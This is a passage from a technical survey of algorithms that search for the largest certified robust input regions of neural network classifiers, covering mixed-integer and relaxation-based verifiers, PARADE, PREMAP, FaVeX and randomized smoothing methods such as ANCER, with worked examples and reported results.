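where $d$ points from $b$ towards the centre, $q$ is perpendicular to $d$, and $\theta$ sets the angle. Chehade and colleagues find the violating input on the ray with the same mixed-integer formulation. But only $k$ can vary, and the margin along a ray is piecewise linear, so a program could simply follow it from one change of slope to the next until it reaches zero.

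Chehade and colleagues state that LEVIS-α always ends with a ball that touches the boundary of the correct region in at least two places, but their proof covers only convex regions. They acknowledge that the centre can oscillate when a narrow neck joins two wide areas, though they expect this to be rare. The algorithm also has no rule that keeps the original input inside the ball, so it is better suited to finding any large safe region, such as the operating range of a controller, than to measuring how far one image can change.

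A second algorithm, LEVIS-β, collects many balls. After finding one, it places the next centre just inside its surface, at 99% of the radius. If that point already lies in a collected ball, the algorithm moves it towards the next violating input until it lies outside them all. When the balls become too small, it samples a new starting point, so it can reach parts of the correct region that are disconnected from the rest.

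The main tests used a network with fewer than 100 neurons that predicts the output of three generators in a model of a small power grid from the demand at three places. An input violates the specification if a predicted output exceeds the generator's limits. At the normal demands of 125, 90 and 100 megawatts, the cube had a radius of 16.24, compared with 4.52 for a bound based on the product of the layers' weight norms. That bound is known to be loose, so we can learn little about relaxed searches from the comparison. Moving the centre with LEVIS-α gave radii three to nine times those of the baselines, which included the exact ball around the original centre. LEVIS-β found 52 balls with radii from 0.10 to 23.58 and a median of 0.42, and most of the small ones were near the boundary.

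Collecting cubes works less well with many features. On MNIST, most of LEVIS-β's radii were below 0.07. In 784 dimensions, volume grows so quickly with width that no feasible number of equal cubes could fill a box only 13% wider than one cube. Chehade and colleagues report the radii and the positions of the centres, but not how much of the correct region the balls cover.

### A faster solver that can overshoot

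To speed up the search for the nearest violating input, Chehade and colleagues replace the switches with complementarity constraints. They write a neuron's input as the difference of two non-negative numbers, only one of which may be positive:

$$\hat z=p-q,\qquad z=p,\qquad p,q\ge 0,\qquad pq\le 0.$$

If the input is 3, then $p=3$ and $q=0$. If it is −3, then $p=0$ and $q=3$, so the neuron outputs zero. These conditions describe the ReLU exactly without integer variables. A solver for smooth problems can handle them once $pq=0$ is loosened slightly to $pq\le 10^{-5}$.

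That solver follows derivatives to a nearby solution, which may not be the best one. The method therefore adds a stage that sorts the neurons into those that are on ($p>0$), off ($q>0$) and undecided ($p=q=0$). It then restores the switches for only the undecided neurons and solves the resulting small mixed-integer problem.

Chehade and colleagues claim a speed-up of up to six times, but they measured a larger one on MNIST. Compared with a mixed-integer program strengthened by CROWN's limits, their method cut the time from 10.48 to 1.34 seconds on MNIST, a factor of 7.8, and from 17.47 to 5.96 seconds on CIFAR-10, a factor of 2.9. The 894 neurons they report match the MNIST network's 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, so only 100 neurons needed a ReLU constraint.

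The solver could stop at a violating input that is closer to the centre than its neighbours but not the closest overall. In the one-input example, a solver that starts to the right of the centre could stop at 0.5. The ball would then extend from −0.5 to 0.5 and include the misclassified inputs between −0.5 and −0.3, so the certificate would be false. A loose relaxation, by contrast, makes the region too small but leaves the certificate valid.

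The result is globally optimal only if the true nearest violating input activates the same neurons as the smooth solver's solution, apart from the undecided ones. In general, nobody can check this without solving the full problem. In the experiments, the solutions came within 0.004 of the optimum on MNIST and 0.0009 on CIFAR-10. For one MNIST image of a 7, the nearest misclassified input was at a distance of 0.1. If the gap of 0.004 is an absolute distance, a ball of that radius could be 4% too wide and contain misclassified inputs in its outermost layer.

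An exact verifier could remove the risk by checking the proposed ball. If it found a misclassified input, that input's distance from the center would be a smaller radius to try next. A full mixed-integer solver is another safeguard because, if time runs out, it still has the nearest misclassified input found so far and a proven lower limit on the distance to any such input. The lower limit is a sound radius, but the distance to the input already found may be too large.

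### One bound for every smaller box

Growing a region forces the search to recompute the relaxation, because the lines that bound each neuron depend on the region. Shrinking doesn't. For a region $R$, a linear relaxation gives a function that never exceeds the margin:

$$w\cdot x'+b\ \le\ m(x')\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ in } R.$$

If this holds for every input in $R$, it holds for every input in any region inside $R$. A search can therefore compute $w$ and $b$ once and use them to choose among all the boxes in $R$.

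For symmetric boxes and one rival class, the best choice has a formula. Let $v=w\cdot x+b$ be the bound's value at the original input $x$, and suppose it is positive. The bound's lowest value on a box is $v-\sum_i|w_i|\varepsilon_i$. Maximising $\sum_i\log\varepsilon_i$ while keeping this at zero or above requires $1/\varepsilon_i=\lambda|w_i|$ for some constant $\lambda$. Each of the $n$ features then uses the same share of $v$, so

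$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{v}{n\,|w_i|}.$$

If a half-width would extend past the edge of $R$, it stops there, and the other features share the unused margin. In the earlier example with margin $2+4d_1+d_2$, the formula gives half-widths of 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25 and 2/(2 × 1) = 1. The augmented Lagrangian method approached this same box in many small steps.

When there are several rival classes, each has its own linear bound, and no simple formula gives the largest box. But the search maximises a concave function under linear constraints, so every local optimum is global. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck at a worse local optimum, although it can when the relaxation changes with the box.

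The drawback is that the bound is fitted to the large region $R$ rather than to the box that the search finally chooses. For example, the parallel lines can certify half-widths up to 1 for the two-neuron network with margin $1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$. If $R$ extends from −1.2 to 1.2, they give the bound $0.15-0.208x$, and the formula allows a half-width of only 0.72. If $R$ extends from −2 to 2, the bound is negative at the centre, so it certifies no box around the centre.

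A fixed bound can also have the wrong slopes. In the two-input example with the parallel lines, the formula returns the box (0.5, 0.625), the same box that the relaxed search for the largest area found. Fixing the bound makes the optimisation easy, but doesn't correct a bound that overstates the effect of widening a feature's range.

### Starting large and cutting down

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, build a search on this idea. Their system, PARADE, looks for boxes in which the network misclassifies every input as one chosen wrong class. The calculation is the same as for correct regions, with the wrong class's score in place of the correct one. They avoid differentiating the relaxation because small changes to a box can change the certified bound a lot, which forces the optimiser to take tiny steps, and because a poor starting box leads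 the optimiser to a small local optimum.

PARADE begins by running attacks on an image and drawing a box around the thousands of adversarial examples they find. This box usually contains other inputs as well. PARADE then repeats the following steps:

1. DeepPoly computes a linear bound $w\cdot x'+b$ on the current box. If its lowest value is not negative, PARADE returns the box.
2. Otherwise PARADE multiplies the shortfall by a factor between 0 and 1 to obtain a tolerance $p$. If $p$ is already very small, PARADE sets it to zero.
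3. A linear program finds the widest box inside the current one on which the old bound stays at or above $-p$.

The last step is a linear program because, for fixed $w$ and $b$, the bound's lowest value is linear in the box's limits $l_i$ and $u_i$:

$$b+\sum_i\big(\max(0,w_i)\,l_i+\min(0,w_i)\,u_i\big).$$

The program maximises the sum of the widths, so it may fix a few pixels at a single value to leave the others wide.

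The tolerance prevents the search from cutting too much with a bound that suits the larger box. In the two-neuron network, a single cut with no tolerance reduces the half-width from 1.2 to 0.72. With the parallel lines and a factor of 0.65, the next cut leaves 1.03 instead. After the lines are recomputed, another cut leaves 1.01, and a final cut with no tolerance leaves 0.99, nearly the largest half-width that the lines can certify.

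A larger factor leads to more rounds and larger regions. Dimitrov and colleagues tested different factors on 46 candidate regions for geometric changes to images, such as scaling and shifting. At 0.45, PARADE averaged 1.6 rounds and 264 seconds and succeeded on 25 regions. At 0.85, it averaged 10.6 rounds and 871 seconds and succeeded on 44. The guaranteed number of images in the median region rose from $10^{59}$ to $10^{113}$.

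If a recomputed bound were never worse than the old one on the smaller box, the shortfall would shrink by at least the chosen factor in every round. Dimitrov and colleagues prove this but note that DeepPoly does not always meet the condition. The parallel lines can also fail to meet it, as the margin $1-0.4x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ shows. Lines computed for the region from −0.6 to 0.5 give a lower limit of 0.973 on the smaller region from −0.5 to 0.5, while lines recomputed for the smaller region give only 0.95. Both limits are valid, so a search could keep the old bound and use whichever is higher.

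### How well cutting works

Dimitrov and colleagues compared PARADE with uniform shrinking, which moves every side of the box inward by the same amount. They counted a search as successful if its region contained more than 1,000 adversarial images:

| Network | Candidate regions | Uniform: successes | Uniform: median size | PARADE: successes | PARADE: median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 53 | 41 | $10^{24}$ | 53 | $10^{121}$ |
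| MNIST, small convolutional | 32 | 31 | $10^{339}$ | 32 | $10^{494}$ |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 29 | 15 | $10^{9}$ | 28 | $10^{137}$ |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 44 | 28 | $10^{360}$ | 44 | $10^{486}$ |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 36 | 26 | $10^{380}$ | 36 | $10^{573}$ |

The largest network has about 62,000 neurons, far more than any in MaRVeL's experiments. But on two of the MNIST networks, the first box was so large that the shortfall exceeded 1,000, and PARADE did not converge. Dimitrov and colleagues had to shrink those boxes uniformly to bring the shortfall below 100 before they could use the linear program.

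The results also suggest that a cut could improve the gradient searches by replacing their final loop, which keeps the box's proportions. In the example with margin $2+4d_1+d_2$, the loop turned half-widths of 0.5 and 0.5 into a box with 64% of the best area. A cut that maximises the area under the fixed bound would leave half-widths of 0.375 and 0.5, giving 75% of the best area. The cut would need no gradient through the relaxation and no stronger verifier.

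Dimitrov and colleagues also adapted Liu and colleagues' gradient search to adversarial regions and compared it with PARADE on an MNIST network with eight layers of 200 neurons. Both methods started from the same boxes and took about 200 seconds. PARADE found regions in all 84 cases, with a median volume of $10^{184}$, while the gradient search found them in 76 cases, with a median of $10^{46}$. The difference between the medians is a factor of about 1.5 for each of the 784 pixels.

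This comparison is evidence about how much the relaxed gradient hurts a search, because neither system used an exact verifier. PARADE also won on volume, even though only Liu and colleagues' method maximises it. But the searches differed in their linear lower bounds for the ReLUs as well as in the gradient. Both also began with an oversized box, which suits PARADE because it is designed to cut the box down, and Dimitrov and colleagues adapted the rival method themselves. The result shows that a search can do better than one using the relaxed gradient without exact verification, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from avoiding that gradient.

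PARADE can also use verifiers that are not differentiable, such as DeepG, the certifier it relies on for rotations and other geometric changes.

### Splitting where the relaxation is loose

When the relaxation of a large region is too loose, a search can also divide the region and keep all the pieces. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this to describe the preimage of a class, which is the set of inputs that a network assigns to that class.

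PREMAP computes a linear lower bound on the margin against each rival class over the whole region. The inputs at which every bound is at least zero form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the network classifies all of them correctly. PREMAP then splits the region in two, computes new bounds for each part, and takes the union of the resulting polytopes. It next splits whichever part has the most correctly classified volume outside its polytope, as estimated from random samples, and repeats the process. A user can stop at any time, and the polytopes found so far remain certified.

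The two-input example needs only one split. On the square from −1 to 1 in both inputs, the network classifies 97.2% of the area correctly, and the parallel lines certify 90%. Splitting at $x_1=0$, where the neuron switches, makes the network linear on each half, so the bounds are exact and together certify the full 97.2%.

For inputs with few features, PREMAP cuts a region in half along one feature. It chooses the feature by trying each cut and comparing the resulting polytopes. This becomes impractical for images, since halving each of $d$ features produces $2^d$ parts. There, PREMAP instead splits unstable neurons into their on and off cases, as branch-and-bound verifiers do.

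PREMAP still uses gradients, but to adjust the slopes of the lines that bound the ReLUs from below rather than the limits of a box. α-CROWN tunes these slopes to raise the bound at the worst input, whereas PREMAP tunes them to enlarge the polytope, using a smooth estimate of how many sampled inputs it contains.

They also add multipliers that let the bound use the fact that a split neuron is on or off in each part. On an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, they set a target of certifying 75% of the correctly classified volume when every pixel may change by a given amount:

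| Change per pixel | Polytopes without multipliers | Coverage | Seconds | Polytopes with multipliers | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 | 2 | 100% | 3 |
| 0.07 | 247 | 75% | 131 | 40 | 76% | 29 |
| 0.08 | 522 | 75% | 306 | 290 | 75% | 218 |
| 0.09 | 733 | 17% | 507 | 563 | 75% | 366 |

So a few dozen polytopes can cover most of a region in 784 dimensions, which small cubes could not do. The number of polytopes needed still grows quickly as the region expands.

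On another MNIST task, with changes of up to 0.04, α-β-CROWN reached no verdict in 267 seconds, while PREMAP covered 100% of the region with two polytopes in 3 seconds. But PREMAP estimates coverage from random samples, so even at 100%, only the polytopes are certified, not the region as a whole. In so many dimensions, the region could contain misclassified inputs that take up too little volume for any sample to hit.

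Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, improved how PREMAP chooses which neuron to split. PREMAP gives priority to neurons that divide the samples evenly, but an even division doesn't indicate how much a split will tighten the bound. PREMAP2 scores neurons mainly by how much relaxation error they pass on to the output. They tested it on traffic-sign images in which an attacker may change a small rectangular patch in any way. The share of tasks that reached 90% coverage within ten minutes rose from 50% to 85% on a fully connected network and from 36% to 70% on a convolutional one. A method that splits only on input features reached 29% and 13%. When Björklund and colleagues switched off their improvements one at a time, they found that the new scores mattered most.

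A union of polytopes is only an intermediate result for someone who wants a single box. The largest box may cross several parts, and it is certified only if the polytopes cover all of it. PREMAP does not search for such a box, but its bounds could support that search because each bound holds on any portion of a box within its part.

### Testing one feature at a time

Work on verified explanations avoids gradients over the box by letting each feature either vary by up to a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ or stay at its original value. The explanation of a classification is the set of features that have to stay fixed. The usual algorithm goes through the features in order, letting each one vary along with those already freed and using a verifier to check whether the class can change. The feature stays free if the verifier proves that the class cannot change, and otherwise returns to its original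 value.

With an exact verifier, one pass over the features is enough. A rejected feature would also fail any later test, because the region only grows as more features become free. The accepted features therefore define a certified box, and no other feature can be freed at full width without losing the certificate.

In practice, verifiers sometimes time out, and this can change the result. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* gives an example with nine features and $\varepsilon=0.6$. The verifier accepts features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for feature 6 and times out on feature 7. If feature 7 then stays fixed, the verifier accepts feature 8 and times out on feature 9, so six features are free. The paper proposes letting an undecided feature keep varying during later tests. Then the verifier finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9, and only five features are certain to be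 free. The proposal separates features shown to matter from those the verifier could not decide, which helps an explanation but can shrink the certified box.

The paper's algorithm, FaVeX, saves time in several ways:

- It tests many features at once. If a group passes, one call settles all of them. If it fails, binary search finds where the trouble starts. With 784 pixels of which 20 must stay fixed, this would take roughly 200 calls instead of 784.
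- It switches back to single features when groups stop passing, since failed group tests waste time.
- It reuses the splits that branch-and-bound made for the previous test, because the next region differs in only a few features.
- It restricts the attacks that look for counterexamples to a smaller space.

Earlier methods struggled when a network had more than tens of ReLUs or an input had more than a few features. FaVeX made the computation considerably faster on small fully connected networks. Combined with the new treatment of undecided features, it also found counterexamples on networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. On one such network with about 230,000 ReLUs, letting undecided pixels vary freed four more pixels in an MNIST image than fixing them did.

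The order of the features matters because each accepted feature uses up some of the margin. Suppose the margin is 1, and freeing three features would lower it by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. If the algorithm frees the 0.9 feature first, only 0.1 remains and the other two fail. If it starts with the two 0.4 features, both pass and only the 0.9 feature fails. In the two-input example, the parallel lines' gradient would put $x_2$ first, which is the worse order.

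FaVeX orders features based on the margin, the quantity its verifier bounds. An exact verifier could produce a more reliable ranking by freeing each feature alone and recording the worst-case margin. That would take 784 verifier calls for an MNIST image and would still miss interactions between features. With the margin $1-5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1+d_2-1)$, either feature can vary by 1 on its own without lowering the margin, but varying both by 1 lowers it to −4. A ranking made at the start cannot account for this interaction, so the search would have to update the ranking after each feature it accepts.

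## Does the problem remain when regions are certified by random sampling?

Randomized smoothing certifies regions without a relaxation or a solver, but a search for the largest such region still uses an approximate gradient. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. If one class gets a large enough share of the votes, a small change to the input cannot alter the returned class, because it barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies.

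The certificate covers this smoothed classifier, not the network on its own. It uses only the network's predictions, so it applies to any classifier without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out.

### From votes to a region

Let $p$ be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, when the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if $p>1/2$, the vote has the same winner everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

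$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28. A second version of the formula also uses the probability of the runner-up class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this version can certify some inputs for which $p$ is below 1/2.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the usual procedure estimates it. It finds the class the network predicts most often on 100 noisy copies of the input, then counts how often the network predicts that class on 100,000 fresh copies. From this count it computes a lower limit on $p$, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and uses the limit in place of $p$ in the formula. If the limit is not above 1/2, the procedure abstains. Even if all 100,000 predictions agree, the limit is only 0.99993, so the radius cannot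 exceed $3.81\sigma$.

For a given vote, the certified radius grows in proportion to the noise level $\sigma$, but more noise also makes the vote less certain. Suppose a network with one input is correct only between −1 and 1, and the original input is 0. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius is about 0.38 for $\sigma=0.1$, 0.91 for $\sigma=0.3$ and 0.46 for $\sigma=1$. At $\sigma=1.5$, fewer than half the copies stay in the correct interval, so no radius can be certified. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows that the best noise level varies widely between images.

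### A noise level for every feature

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, extend the certificate to Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The vote has the same winner for every change $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\ \le\ r,\qquad r=\tfrac12\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the top two classes. They keep the noise independent across features, so feature $i$ has its own noise level $\sigma_i$. The region is then an ellipsoid that extends a distance $\sigma_i r$ from the input along feature $i$.

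They measure its size by the geometric mean of these distances, $r\,(\prod_i\sigma_i)^{1/n}$ for $n$ features, much as Liu and colleagues did for boxes. Raising $\sigma_i$ increases the product but usually lowers $r$, which shrinks the ellipsoid along every feature.

In the earlier example with margin $2+4d_1+d_2$ and one rival class, $r=2/\sqrt{16\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$. With equal noise levels, the certified region is a disc of radius 0.49. When $\sigma_2$ is four times $\sigma_1$, it is an ellipse that extends 0.35 along the first feature and 1.41 along the second, with 2.1 times the area of the disc. The best box also had proportions of 1 to 4.

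The sizes of ellipsoids and boxes are not directly comparable in high dimensions. The largest box inside an ellipsoid has half-widths equal to the ellipsoid's semi-axes divided by $\sqrt n$, which is about 55 for the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image.

### ANCER's substitute for the vote

ANCER chooses the noise for each input by gradient ascent on the ellipsoid's size. It starts from the best uniform noise it found for that input and takes 100 steps, each using 100 noisy copies of the input. The objective also favors a larger extent in the ellipsoid's narrowest direction, and the search resets any $\sigma_i$ that falls below its starting value. Both measures help the ellipsoid contain the ball that uniform noise would have certified.

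To get a derivative, ANCER writes the noise in feature $i$ as $\sigma_i$ times a standard normal draw and backpropagates through the network. It averages the probabilities that the network assigns to each class instead of counting votes. A tiny change in $\sigma_i$ almost never changes the class of any noisy copy, so the derivative of the vote count is zero nearly everywhere. A copy with a probability of 0.55 for the correct class counts as 0.55 in the average rather than as a whole vote.

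This gradient has two kinds of error. Sampling noise comes from the random choice of copies. Using four times as many copies halves it, and it partly cancels over successive steps because each step draws new copies. Substitute bias comes from replacing votes with probabilities, and using more copies does not remove it.

A small calculation shows that the bias can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose the network with margin $m=2+4d_1+d_2$ gives the correct class a probability of $\Phi(m/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the inverse of $\Phi^{-1}$. With infinitely many copies, the averaged probabilities give

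$$r_{\text{soft}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{4+16\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}.$$

The extra 4 under the root hides part of the cost of adding noise. At $\sigma_1=\sigma_2=0.5$, the derivatives of the logarithm of the size are:

| Calculated from | Derivative in $\sigma_1$ | Derivative in $\sigma_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | −0.88 | +0.88 |
| Averaged probabilities | +0.03 | +0.94 |

The search should reduce the noise in the first feature, but the averaged probabilities make it increase that noise slightly. The harm is temporary here because the 4 matters less as the noise grows, which brings the search closer to the right proportions, and because the overall noise level doesn't affect the true size when the margin is linear. But for the network that is correct only between −1 and 1, too much noise would shrink the certified region.

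Pushing the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 would reduce the bias but increase sampling noise, because only copies near a decision boundary would then contribute much to the gradient. A search could also avoid the substitute by correlating votes with the size of the noise in each feature, much as PGPE does with losses in training. But with 100 copies and 3,072 features, the estimate would be mostly sampling noise.

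ANCER's published code adds another distortion by clipping the averaged probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. When the probabilities of the top two classes are both outside these limits, the estimated $r$ stays constant, and the search adds noise regardless of its effect on the vote.

### Fresh samples and remembered regions

As in the relaxed searches, a poor gradient can lead to a smaller region or none, but it cannot make ANCER's certificates less reliable. Once the search ends, ANCER fixes the noise levels and runs the usual procedure with fresh copies. Because these copies were not used to choose the noise levels, the 0.1% limit on the error holds whatever those levels are. If ANCER reused the search's copies, the guarantee would fail, because the search could have fitted the noise levels to lucky draws. Even with fresh copies, certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 could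 produce up to ten false certificates on average.

Choosing new noise for every input causes a separate problem, because the certificate assumes that every input in the ellipsoid gets the same noise. A neighbouring input would have its own search and get different noise, so the vote could have a different winner even though the first input's certificate ruled this out.

ANCER handles this by storing each input with its class and certified region. If a new input lies inside a stored region with a different class, ANCER abstains. If the input lies outside that region but its own region overlaps it, ANCER replaces the new region with a ball small enough to avoid the stored one. The stored list grows with use, and the answers can depend on the order of the inputs. Eiras and colleagues found few overlaps. In their reported results, they abstained whenever two regions overlapped, which makes the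 figures conservative.

### How much larger the ellipsoids were

Eiras and colleagues tested the full CIFAR-10 test set and 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They compared ANCER with one uniform noise level for all images and with a uniform level chosen for each image. The table gives the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. The last column uses the geometric mean of the ellipsoid's extents:

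| Dataset and training | One uniform level | Uniform level per image | Ball inside ANCER's ellipsoid | ANCER's ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial examples | 0.83 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10, radius in the training objective | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.48 |
| ImageNet, noisy images | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.98 |
| ImageNet, adversarial examples | 1.29 | 1.43 | 1.81 | 1.97 |

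ANCER's ellipsoids were 38% to 61% larger by this measure than the balls with a noise level chosen per image. For a CIFAR-10 image, a 59% increase would multiply the volume by about $10^{600}$. ANCER also ran for more steps, but when Eiras and colleagues gave the uniform search 100 extra steps on one network, it still didn't reach the same values of $r$. ANCER's search increased certification time from 1.6 to 2.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and from 110 to 147 seconds per ImageNet image.

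These gains show that the approximate gradient is useful, but they don't measure how much of the possible volume it misses, because nobody knows the best noise levels for these images.

On one CIFAR-10 network, Eiras and colleagues averaged the noise levels that ANCER had found for all the images and used that average for every image. The certified regions had an average size of 0.38, compared with 0.57 for uniform noise and 0.99 for ANCER. This contrasts with Liu and colleagues' finding that boxes around different images have nearly the same proportions, although the averaging may also have given some images too much noise overall.

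### Removing directions instead of searching

In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) enlarge the certified region by changing the classifier. They find the directions in which the training images vary most and keep only an input's components along these directions. They then add uniform noise to the components, rebuild an image from them and classify it.

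If the columns of $U$ are the directions they keep, and the vote certifies a radius $R$ among the components, the certified region in the original space is

$$\{\delta:\ \lVert U^\top\delta\rVert\le R\}.$$

This region is a cylinder because the projection removes any change perpendicular to all the retained directions, and such a change cannot affect the answer however large it is. With two features and only the first retained, the region would be an infinite strip.

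To compare volumes, Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part of the cylinder that contains valid images, and they calculate a lower bound on that part. They kept 450 directions for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN, out of 3,072:

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Median volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 87.8% | $10^{-4377}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | ANCER | 87.4% | $10^{-3881}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | Projection | 85.8% | $10^{-3175}$ |
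| SVHN | Uniform noise | 92.6% | $10^{-4280}$ |
| SVHN | ANCER | 91.2% | $10^{-4031}$ |
| SVHN | Projection | 91.4% | $10^{-1578}$ |

On CIFAR-10, the projected regions are about 2.5 times as large per feature as those from uniform noise, and on SVHN they are 7.6 times as large. The comparison favours ANCER because Pfrommer and colleagues ran it without the stored regions that make its certificates valid.

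Some of the extra volume protects against real attacks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked ordinary networks using only directions in which the images vary little. These attacks succeeded about as often as unrestricted ones when they could change each pixel about four times as much. The projection blocks any such attack that stays within the discarded directions. But it doesn't help find the largest certified region of an existing network, because it replaces that network with a different classifier.

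### Non-uniform noise since 2025

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, replace ANCER's search with a small trained network. The network takes an image and outputs a noise level for every pixel and an offset that shifts the noisy copies. At a radius of 1 on CIFAR-10, they report that 77% of images are correctly classified and certified, against 34% for ANCER. The 34% matches Eiras and colleagues' result for ANCER with one base network, but they reached 53% with another.

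A more serious problem with the 77% is that Hong and colleagues compute the noise from the clean image and assume that it stays the same for every altered version. A deployed classifier receives only the altered image, so it would compute different noise. Sun and colleagues' theorem requires the noise level to be constant throughout the certified region, and Hong and colleagues do not verify that it is. The assumption is especially favorable to their result because the offset could carry information about the clean image's class into every vote. Their versions with fixed noise for a whole dataset avoid this problem. One of these, trained together with the classifier, also certified much larger volumes than uniform noise, so shared noise may work better when the network has trained with it.

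Sun and colleagues meet the condition with a second smoothed classifier, which selects a noise level from a short list. A certificate for this classifier guarantees that the selection stays the same within some radius, and the final radius is the smaller of this one and the radius certified for the main classifier. If the two certificates fail with probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the combined certificate fails with probability at most $\alpha+\beta$. The method avoids storing regions but adds about 60% to the computation at inference. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative improvements in certified accuracy over earlier input-dependent methods of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

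To label their training images, they estimate the certified radius at each listed noise level and take the best. This avoids ANCER's gradient and its substitute for the vote, but it works because every pixel of an image gets the same noise level, which leaves only one number to choose and makes the certified region a ball. Adding a few ellipsoid shapes to the list seems possible, but trying every combination of 3,072 noise levels is infeasible.

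Non-uniform noise doesn't always help. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports a test of noise restricted to a chosen set. At a radius of 0.5, the best restricted method correctly certified 381 of 2,000 images, compared with 529 for ordinary smoothing.

### A different guarantee and a different error

Smoothing's guarantee, unlike that of a sound relaxation, can fail with a small probability. It also covers only the vote, so anyone who relies on it must run the network many times for each classification.

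In return, smoothing works on much larger networks. Eiras and colleagues used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the kind of deep classifier whose output Li and colleagues found hard to bound tightly. But certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies of each still takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026).

The gradient error also has a different source. Smoothing runs the real network on every copy, so no relaxation error builds up with depth. The two remaining errors, sampling noise and bias, are also easier to separate. Repeating ANCER's search with more copies would show how much volume is lost to sampling noise. Repeating it with sharper probabilities, and enough copies to keep that noise low, would show how much is lost to bias. Fresh votes could certify every result in the same way. Eiras and colleagues did not report such a test.
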